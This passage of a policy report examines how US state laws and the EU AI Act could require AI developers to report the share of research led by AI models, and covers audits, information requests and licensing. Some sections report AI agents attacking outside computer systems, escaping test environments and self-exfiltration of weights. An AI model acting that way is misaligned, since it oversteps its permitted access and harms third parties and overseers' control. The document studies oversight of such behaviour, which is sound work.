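- It says that its models do only a little of its research, when its own tracking shows 26%. The auditor could compare the two and report a misleading statement, if the difference mattered to the risk.
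- It says truthfully that it has found no catastrophic risk, and leaves out the share. The auditor would have no violation to report.

An audit can therefore expose a false or unsupported report, but it can't make a developer disclose information that the law doesn't require. The test-case developer would send the third summary.

Even an auditor who thought the rise important might not be able to tell the state about it. The audit report must cover compliance, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The auditor could mention the 26% under the last two headings. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer can redact trade secrets, and would probably redact the automation figure as one.

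The Act is unclear about whether officials can see unredacted audit reports. It lets them request access to the report only "with redactions", but it also exempts from public disclosure any unredacted audit report they hold, which suggests that the drafters expected them to obtain some. The legislature should resolve this, since an auditor is much more useful to a government that can read the findings. The FRONTIER Act in Congress handles this better because its verifiers would report directly to the Commerce Department.

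| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Registration renewed | Every two years, or on material change | Every year, or on material change |
| Incident report | 72 hours, to DIGIT | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Power to add reports | Arguable, under section 1429 | At most through the registration form |
| Must the test-case developer report the rise? | No, unless the office adopts a rule | No, though an auditor would probably see it |

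Illinois has no counterpart to section 1429. Its registration statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", so the agency could try to ask for the share of AI-led research on that form. That request would face the same objection as in New York, that the form exists to identify companies.

The two laws could reinforce each other. If New York required the figure in its internal-use summaries, a developer would probably send Illinois the same document to save work. The Illinois auditor would then check the figure even though Illinois does not require it.

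Illinois allows a developer to comply with a designated federal law instead of the state Act if the federal law requires equivalent incident reports and audits. These conditions don't mention internal-use summaries, so a developer might be able to stop sending them even if no federal agency received anything similar.

### California's rules for auditors

California has approached the same problem through rules for auditors. As introduced in 2025, Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards, and it would have created a public channel for reporting their misconduct. Senate Bill 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. Both bills are part of the framework for independent auditors that Newsom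 approved in September 2026.

Rules like these make it easier for a developer, an investor or a court to find a competent auditor, and riskier for an auditor to approve whatever a client presents. But SB 53, which creates California's internal-use summaries, doesn't require anyone to audit them. Under the two bills as originally designed, an auditor would see the test-case developer's 26% only if the developer chose to hire one, and the auditor would have no duty to report it to the state. California could combine its approach with Illinois's by requiring large developers to have an enrolled auditor check their summaries.

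### Cost and capture

Even a $1 million audit every year would cost the smallest company covered a tiny fraction of its revenue, so expense is a weak objection. Staff time and the risk of leaks are more serious concerns, because the auditor has to question the people who run the research and read documents that competitors would want. The Illinois security rules reduce the risk of leaks but slow the auditor down. If several states adopted audits with different standards, the burden would multiply, so states should accept one another's reports.

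The small pool of independent experts may be a harder problem than the price of audits, but more people are qualified to check a reported figure than to judge a model's safety. An accountant and an engineer could sample tasks and check the logs to see whether the developer had applied its own definition of "led" consistently.

A stronger objection is that developers may capture their auditors. In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The state bans payment conditional on results, but the auditor still has an interest in keeping the client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million from the company in a single year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The Illinois ban on financial interests may or may not cover consulting contracts of that kind.

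Defenders of private audits can reply that this is a fault in how companies hire auditors, and that governments can fix it. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

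A smoke reading at a factory is easier to repeat than a judgement about who led a research task at an AI company, but the remedy would be easy to copy. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act. It could collect the audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and have a second auditor recheck a few figures each year.

Audits can also encourage companies to make vaguer promises. The Illinois auditor compares a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote. A developer that promises to reassess its safeguards whenever the share of AI-led research rises by five percentage points can fail its audit. Promising to reassess them "as appropriate" makes failure almost impossible, so frameworks may become vaguer once audits begin. This would be less of a problem for a figure that the law itself required, because the developer couldn't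 escape the auditor by promising less.

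## The EU AI Act: what providers must already report about internal research use

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover models that a developer never releases, but the EU AI Act may not. Its duties on general-purpose models start when a provider (broadly, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name) places the model on the EU market, and it is unsettled whether use inside the company can count as doing so. If it can, the Act and its code of practice already require providers to assess the risks of automated research. Providers that sign the code must also describe how their models take part in that research, but not how much of it the models do.

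### When a model counts as on the market

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a model plus whatever it needs to do a job, such as an interface, tools and permissions. The Act covers a system once its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

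Under Article 3, a provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The provider can be based anywhere. Selling access to customers in Paris clearly qualifies, but it is much less obvious that a company supplies the market when it lets its own researchers use a model.

If the Act covered only the AI system and not the model, it would produce hardly any reports. Its demanding rules for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI research is not on the list. The duties that could reveal research automation all apply to models.

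The Act also excludes some research:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider specifically builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

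### The argument for covering internal models

Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* finds the most persuasive argument in recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs in the law's preamble that explain its articles. The argument has four steps.

1. A model can't do much research by itself. It needs access to the company's code, tools for running experiments and permission to use computing power. Once the company adds these, the model is part of a system.
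2. When the company gives that system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the provider puts that system into service.
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. This supports the argument that the Act can cover internal use, because the exception would otherwise be unnecessary.

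The exception probably doesn't help frontier developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, excludes models "with systemic risk" from the exception. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Even if the exception covered these models, research that produces a company's next commercial model looks essential to a product. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties apply to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product.

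Another route is to read "commercial activity" broadly. The EU's deforestation regulation uses a similar phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. But if any business use counted as placing a model on the market, that would differ little from putting a system into service. Pistillo accepts that this may be a reason to reject the broad reading.

He also points out that if the Act excluded internal models, it would still cover a company's internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not those built on its most powerful ones. That would be hard to explain in a law that singles out powerful models for extra duties.

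Kwon and Casper also conclude that most general-purpose models in operational internal use would be covered, but they cite Pistillo's analysis for this, so they do not independently confirm it.

### The argument against

A developer would probably begin with the definition in Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. On an ordinary reading, that covers a model that has only done AI research inside the company. Such a model would not be a general-purpose model under the Act, and none of the duties would apply.

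The reply is that this exclusion lasts only until the company places the model on the market, which under recital 97 happens when staff start using the finished system. That reply depends mostly on a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let recitals override them. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to discount recital 109, which seems to exempt more research than Article 2(6) does. A developer could use the same rule against recital 97. Article 2 covers putting systems into service but doesn't mention putting models into service, so a recital arguably can't add that.

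The Commission could reasonably answer that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means, but no court has yet accepted this argument.

Article 2(8) exempts research on a model, such as training and testing it, but not research that the finished model does. A company can rely on the exemption while it trains a model, but the exemption ends for that model once the company uses it to develop the next one. The exemption may still cover the development of the next model.

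The exemption for scientific research is also narrow. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation distinguishes laboratory experiments, which use less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, from work to develop products or scale up production. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be scientific research, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

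The analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded applied research as scientific too. A company's purpose can also be hard to establish, because a general discovery about learning could end up in the design of its next product. Still, if a general model leads a quarter of a company's AI research, most of it aimed at better models to sell, science can hardly be the model's sole purpose.

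A company may be able to avoid this by building a research-only system around a general model and claiming the exemption for the system, since Article 2(6) exempts systems "or" models. Pistillo considers it an open question whether that would work.

The Act's geographic limits leave a bigger gap. The recital 97 argument depends on the company putting the system into service in the EU. The Act covers some systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, but that rule doesn't extend to models. A developer that let only its American staff use a research model would therefore have a good argument that it had never placed the model on the EU market.

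The case that the Act covers internal use seems somewhat stronger when staff in the EU use the model. The Commission, which alone enforces these duties, supports that reading in its published answers. But a developer could reasonably argue otherwise, which makes this reading a weak basis for a reporting system.

### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's design, how the provider trained it and on what data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover evaluations and adversarial testing.

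A provider could complete every item without revealing how much of the work its models did. It has to explain its main design choices, for example, but not whether a person or a model made them. The computing power it reports covers training the model, but not using earlier models to plan the training. The fivefold rise in the hypothetical laboratory's spending on running models internally would therefore not appear.

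Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, keep it secure, evaluate it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Unlike California's law, the Act has no revenue threshold, so a laboratory with no sales could still be covered if its model counted as on the market.

The Act's duty to assess risks comes closest to covering automated AI research. Under Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must consider risks that may stem from the "development" of such models as well as their use. Recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models. A provider whose models build their own successors should therefore assess how that affects human oversight. Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents, but not to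 send this assessment to anyone.

### Where the code of practice mentions automated research

The safety and security chapter of the code of practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a model report documenting the assessment before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. The chapter concerns four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also mentions automated research in three places, though not as one of the four risks.

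| Part of the code | What the signatory must do | What the test-case developer could truthfully write |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3 | Treat "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk | "The model can complete many research tasks under supervision" |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe how it has used the model, and expects to use it, in developing, overseeing or evaluating models | "Our researchers use it to write code and to design and run experiments" |
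| Measure 7.3 | Describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with other AI models | "We will use our internal models to improve the training process" |

This is more than California receives, because signatories of the EU code have to consider automated research and are asked specifically, under Measure 7.1, about using one model to develop another. But all three of the developer's answers would be true whether models led 1% of the research or 26%.

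Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research use or don't specify indicators. The EU system arguably has both problems.

Updates could matter more than the first report. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include giving the model more tools or more computing power when it runs. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

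A large rise in AI-led research could undermine the justification. If a company called the risks acceptable because its researchers checked the model's work, that checking may no longer be adequate once each researcher supervises many agents at once. But the company makes that judgement itself, and Kwon and Casper warn that it could treat every small change as immaterial, even if the changes together were large. If the share of research that models lead rises by about four percentage points a month, comparing each month with the one before might never trigger an update. The company should instead compare current levels with those in the last report that the AI Office received.

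Under Measure 4.1, signatories also set their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. They could treat internal use as less dangerous because only employees have access, even though internal versions of a model may have fewer safeguards than public ones.

### Who signed, and what refusal means

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the chapter's signatories, according to METR. Meta declined to sign.

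A company that refuses to sign the code must still show the Commission that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but it has not committed to sending a model report in the code's format or to describing its use of models in AI research. The Commission could request the same information, but an official would first have to think to ask for it.

The Commission has approved the code and told signatories that they can expect "increased trust" and that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. This gives the code considerable practical force, although it is voluntary. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

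### Serious incidents

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models.

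Computer intrusions fit this definition badly. An attack that steals passwords may hurt no one and damage nothing physical, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code therefore add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but neither is binding law. The code's deadlines range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other harm, with five days for a cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then file a final report. These reports must explain the causes and the chain of events, so a report on an incident involving a research agent could reveal a good deal about how the company uses such agents.

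During 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked or misused other organisations' computer systems several times. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face but did not report a May incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

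The law left OpenAI room for argument on three points. It is unclear whether a "breach" includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The Institute thinks it does, partly because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example. In self-exfiltration, the model itself copies its weights out of a secure environment. It is also unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and whether companies must report near misses.

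The scope of the reporting duty was also a problem in the Hugging Face case, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty. It argues that the report then had to cover the internal model too, because a report without it would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

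The Institute suggests that the uncertainty may partly explain the missing report on the RubyGems incident. That is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI may have considered the incident minor. Both that incident and the Australian breach also happened before the AI Office could enforce the Act. Still, the episode shows that a company can leave an incident unreported and have a legal argument for doing so.

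The Institute recommends new guidelines that explicitly cover attacks by models and near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk. It would also extend the duty to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU, though it doubts that the present Act allows this. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions as aviation regulators do. Such rewards could work well for incidents, because the company usually knows that something went wrong. They would do less to encourage reporting on research automation, because a company would first have to know that anyone wants the figure.

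### The test case: a model already on the EU market

Suppose the test-case developer signs the code and releases its best model in the EU in January, instead of keeping it internal. In February it starts using the same model for more of its research, and by August models lead 26% of the work.

In its January report, the developer would tell the AI Office that the model helps to develop other models, and how well it performs research tasks. If the developer decided in spring that the rise did not affect its risk assessment, it would not have to send an early update. A six-month update would be due in July unless an exception applied, but the developer could repeat its earlier description of how researchers use the model. The AI Office would know what kind of work the model does and might suspect that the amount was growing, but would not receive the percentage.

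A careful developer might include the figure to justify concluding that the risks were still acceptable. A developer that had not signed the code would have even less reason to include it, because it would not have committed to sending these reports. It would instead keep its technical documentation ready and wait for a request.

### The test case: an unreleased model

In the original test case, the developer uses its research models only internally. If staff in the EU use them and the recital 97 argument is right, the developer has placed them on the market and has the same duties as for a released model. A signatory to the code would then have to submit a model report before the first internal use in the EU. Kwon and Casper assume that for internal-only models the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, because the code requires the detailed reports for models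 placed on the market. Companies probably do behave this way now, but the assumption is hard to reconcile with the view that internal use can itself place a model on the market.

If the argument is wrong, or only staff outside the EU use the models, the developer does not have to report on them. The AI Office might still learn that they exist if the developer also sold another model in the EU and planned to use the internal ones to improve it, because Measure 7.3 would require a general description of that plan. A developer that sold nothing in the EU would not have to provide this description.

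Under either reading, the developer would not have to report the rise from 1% to 26%.

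## EU clauses that could add a reporting duty without a new law

The AI Act lets the Commission add some detail to providers' duties without a new law. The Commission could use one clause to make every provider record the share of research that models lead, and another to request that figure from a single provider, probably getting an answer within weeks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept these powers but removed the Commission's power to give the code of practice general validity across the EU.

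None of the clauses lets the Commission widen the Act's scope. Whether they can be used for a model that a company keeps internal therefore depends on what counts as placing a model on the market, which is unsettled.

The Act sets the period for objecting to a delegated act but no overall timetable for these steps, so the durations below are rough estimates.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Procedure and likely time | Who can stop it | Whom it binds |
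|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring what Annex XI requires | Delegated act; about a year | Parliament or Council | All providers covered |
| 53(6) | Change the lists in Annexes XI and XII | Delegated act; about a year | Parliament or Council | All providers covered |
| 56(6) | Publish a view on whether the code is adequate | Assessment; a few months | Nobody, but it must weigh the opinion of the member states' AI Board | Nobody |
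| 56(9) | Set common rules if the code is inadequate | Implementing act; six months to a year | Member states, by qualified majority | All providers covered |
| 91 | Request documents and information | Written request; weeks | Nobody beforehand | One provider per request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Consultation of the AI Board, then testing; months | Nobody beforehand | One provider |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Preliminary findings and a reply; a year or more | The Court of Justice, afterwards | One provider |

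### Adding a figure to the annex

Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI, the list of what a provider's technical documentation must contain, by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments". The recent rise in AI-led research would surely qualify. The clause also covers Annex XII, but that annex lists what a provider must tell companies that build products on its model, so a figure on research automation added there would go to those companies and not to the regulator.

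Article 53(5) lets the Commission "detail" how providers measure what Annex XI requires, so that their documentation is comparable and verifiable. It mentions computing power and energy in particular but isn't limited to them. In a 2016 case about EU infrastructure funding, the Court of Justice held that a power to "detail" part of a law lets the Commission supplement the law in a separate act, but not change its text. The Commission therefore couldn't use Article 53(5) to add the share of AI-led research to the annex. If the annex were amended to include that share, the Commission could use Article 53(5) to define when a model has "led" a task, which would make different companies' figures comparable.

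Before adopting either act, the Commission would consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for four weeks of comments. Under the amended Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is normally 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. They can reject the act but not rewrite it. Legislators who have just passed a law to simplify the AI Act might well object to a new reporting duty.

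The Commission holds these powers for five years from August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke them at any time. Revocation doesn't affect delegated acts already in force, so an annex entry added by one would remain.

### A specimen entry

The following text could become point 4 in Section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk:

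> For each calendar year in which the provider worked on the model: the annual and quarterly percentages of research and development tasks for the model that AI models completed with only high-level human direction; the method of calculation; and any change of method since the previous year.

The quarterly figures are necessary because a yearly average would hide how fast the share rose. Suppose the share at the test-case developer climbs steadily from 1% in February to 26% in August and then stays there. If the number of tasks is the same every month, the yearly average is about 17%, while the quarterly figures are about 2%, 14%, 25% and 26%.

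The entry covers work on a particular model because Article 53 requires documentation of models, not companies. A figure for all of a company's research would be more informative, but a provider could object that the Commission had used a model's documentation to require a report on the whole company. The narrower wording can still cover work done by internal models. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next version of one it sells in the EU, that work is part of the sold model's development and belongs in its documentation. However, a provider could decline to attribute its general research to any particular model, so the method would need a rule for shared work.

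Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty requires that the specimen reporting duty change only a "non-essential" element of the Act. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they gave border guards powers over people and ships that involved political choices and affected fundamental rights. Requiring a percentage to be reported in confidence is far less intrusive than giving border guards those powers.

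The specimen would probably survive a provider's best objection, which is that the figure describes how a company organises its work, while the rest of the annex describes the model. Annex XI already requires "relevant information" on the process of developing the model, and that process includes who or what did the work. A version that limited the share of AI-led research, or required providers to publish it, would involve the kind of political choice that the treaty reserves for legislators.

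The specimen also leaves the Act's scope unchanged. Once a model is on the market, its provider has to document how it was developed, and Annex XI already requires facts about training, nearly all of which happens before that point. This answers a provider who argues that the Act exempts research on a model before it reaches the market.

The entry can't make providers send the figure to the AI Office every year, because Article 53 requires them to hand over their documentation only on request. If the entry required them to file it each January, the Commission would be changing the article through its annex. The specimen therefore creates a yearly record that the AI Office would still have to request.

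### What remains of the code clauses

Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity. The Omnibus deleted this power from Article 56(6). Its recitals explain that codes have limited legal effect, so an implementing act wasn't strictly necessary. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result.

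The loss probably matters little for research automation. The code doesn't require companies to report a figure on it, and approval would not have added that requirement. It is also unclear whether general validity would have bound companies that refused to sign.

Article 56(9) is stronger because it allows rules that would bind every provider covered, including those that refused to sign the code, such as Meta. The clause, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules could cover the sources of systemic risk and how providers document their assessments. For example, when a provider assesses the risk of losing control of models that do AI research, the Commission could require it to state what share of that research the models lead.

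Common rules can't create a new duty. In a 2014 case about the EU's job-matching network, the Court held that an implementing act may add detail but may not supplement or amend the law, even in its non-essential parts. Providers already have to assess risks from the development of their models, so common rules could probably specify what that assessment must contain. A rule that every provider must send the AI Office a quarterly report would be much harder to defend, because neither article requires one.

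A committee of member state representatives would vote on the rules. A qualified majority in favour obliges the Commission to adopt them, and a qualified majority against blocks them, although the Commission can then take them to an appeal committee. Without a qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually go ahead, unless a simple majority of member states opposes the rules or they concern certain sensitive subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. Parliament can object that the rules exceed the Commission's powers, but it has no veto.

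The harder obstacle is political. The AI Office would have to declare that the code it helped produce is inadequate, even though most leading developers signed it expecting it to show their compliance. The Office is unlikely to do this just to get one figure reported. It might if automated research made much of the code's approach to risk obsolete, since Article 56 requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives.

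Revising the code would be easier. Under Article 56, codes should contain key performance indicators "as appropriate", and participants should report regularly on their results. The AI Office must also encourage reviews of the code. The share of research led by AI would be a reasonable indicator, and a revised code could require signatories to report it every quarter. But a company could decline to sign the new version.

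The Commission could also add to its guidelines that "relevant information" on a model's development includes the share of the work that AI led. Since July 2025, the guidelines have mainly explained which models and providers the duties cover. No other institution could veto the addition. It wouldn't bind a provider that disagreed, but the provider would know what the AI Office was likely to ask.

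### Asking one provider

The European Commission can already ask for the figure. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The provider "shall supply" that information.

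Developers don't currently have to document the share of their research led by AI, so the Commission would have to show that it needs the figure to check compliance. The best basis is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. The AI Office could ask the test-case developer for the percentage of research tasks its models had led in each month since January, using any measure it already kept, and for an explanation of how its risk assessment accounted for the change. The developer already tracks the percentage, so it could answer quickly.

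A request for information must state its purpose specifically. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled a request that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement in a competition case, because the Commission had explained the purpose of its very long questionnaire too vaguely. A short question about one figure, tied to a named duty, would be much less likely to be annulled.

The Commission can also seek information when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, makes a substantiated request. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, which include warning of systemic risks, but the Commission wouldn't have to be checking a particular provider's compliance. Yoshua Bengio, a panel member, co-wrote the paper in which Chan, Winter and colleagues urge governments to consider mandatory reports on research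 automation.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The AI Office can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation could establish whether a model can run experiments by itself, but it would reveal little about how much of the company's research the model leads, because that information appears only in the company's records.

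Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives a false or incomplete answer, or refuses access for an evaluation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory with no sales, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

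Articles 92 and 101 also require the Commission to adopt implementing acts setting procedures for evaluations and fines. These acts can regulate the selection of experts or a company's rights of defence, but they can't add to what providers must document.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties. These powers would do little to get research automation reported, because the duties that could reveal it apply only to models, which the powers don't cover.

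### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office used its powers over model providers within weeks of gaining them in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

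Some developers of the most advanced models received requests about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies, which hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, had to explain their training data and how they comply with copyright law. As Mondaq describes them, neither set of requests covered research automation.

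Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking it didn't have to answer. Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and other requests for models. A provider that didn't answer would be relying on the title against the plain words of the article.

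Not every leading developer received the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Sending questions only to selected developers is sensible when officials want to fill gaps in what they know, but it wouldn't produce comparable figures across the industry.

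On 6 November the Commission next asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments. It wanted to know how many had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A gradual rise in AI-led research would be even easier to miss, because there would be no victim to complain.

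The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The article also relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was expected to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission's spokesman confirmed only that officials were studying the answers. By early December, the Commission had neither announced an investigation nor fined either company.

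A company could resist a question about internal research by citing the Commission's position on testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. No model gets out in the test case, but the AI Office could avoid the dispute by asking about a model already on sale in the EU.

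The AI Office appears interested in the automation of AI research. On 16 November, it gave the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, a survey of technological developments that included research automation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Office has few people to spare for the subject. At the time of Agence Europe's report, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Reading one percentage per company would take them much less time than reading another set of incident reports.

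### Which route would catch the test case

Suppose the test-case developer sells one model in the EU and uses unreleased models to build its successor, and the share of that work led by AI starts to rise in February 2027. If the AI Office asked for monthly figures on 1 June and the developer replied as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic did in November, officials would have the figures by 19 June, much sooner than through any other EU route. They would show a rise from 1% in February to more than 13% in May, three months before the share reached 26%.

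The AI Office might not know to ask, because this developer has published nothing that would prompt the question. It could solve this by asking every provider of a model with systemic risk the same question. It could ask again each quarter, but providers might eventually object that it was using individual requests to create a general reporting duty that the Act doesn't contain. If the developer sold nothing in the EU and only its American staff used the models, it could argue that the Commission had no power to ask.

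An annex entry would come too late for this rise. If the Commission started drafting in January 2027, the entry might take effect in early 2028, and the first full year it covered would end that December. Providers would complete their first records in January 2029. The Commission could shorten the wait by also requiring figures for 2027 from providers that already had them.

But the entry would bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those that had never received an information request, until the Commission or the legislators changed it. A provider has to answer an information request only once, and the next commissioner may have other priorities.

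The Commission could use both. It could send a first round of requests to learn which measures companies already keep, then base the annex entry and its method on the most useful one. Once the figure was part of the required documentation, the AI Office could collect it each January with a short request. The Office would no longer have to argue that the figure was necessary for assessing compliance, because Article 91 applies that test only to information beyond what a provider must already keep.

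## Licence conditions: nuclear power, and the permits AI developers might hold

The AI Office can fine a provider that withholds a figure, but the provider can carry on with its research in the meantime. If a company needed a licence for that research, it could lose the right to continue. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to develop AI, so the best evidence on how licence conditions work comes from other industries. Nuclear power has some of the most detailed licence conditions.

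### British nuclear site licences

In Great Britain, a company needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it installs or operates a reactor. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the company typically needs the licence before it places the first structural concrete that matters for nuclear safety, long before any fuel arrives. ONR grants each licence to one named company for one defined site, and the company can't transfer it.

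ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and can change or remove any of them at any time. Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions. Most set a goal and leave the method to the licensee, which writes its own arrangements for matters such as staff training. ONR can approve any part of these arrangements, and the licensee then can't alter that part unless ONR approves the change. In California, by contrast, a developer can rewrite its frontier AI framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change.

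Condition 7, reproduced in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting three kinds of incident: those that other conditions mention, those that ONR specifies, and those that the licensee considers it necessary to include. ONR can therefore add a new kind of incident by writing to the licensee, whereas California's legislature would have to amend a statute to do the same.

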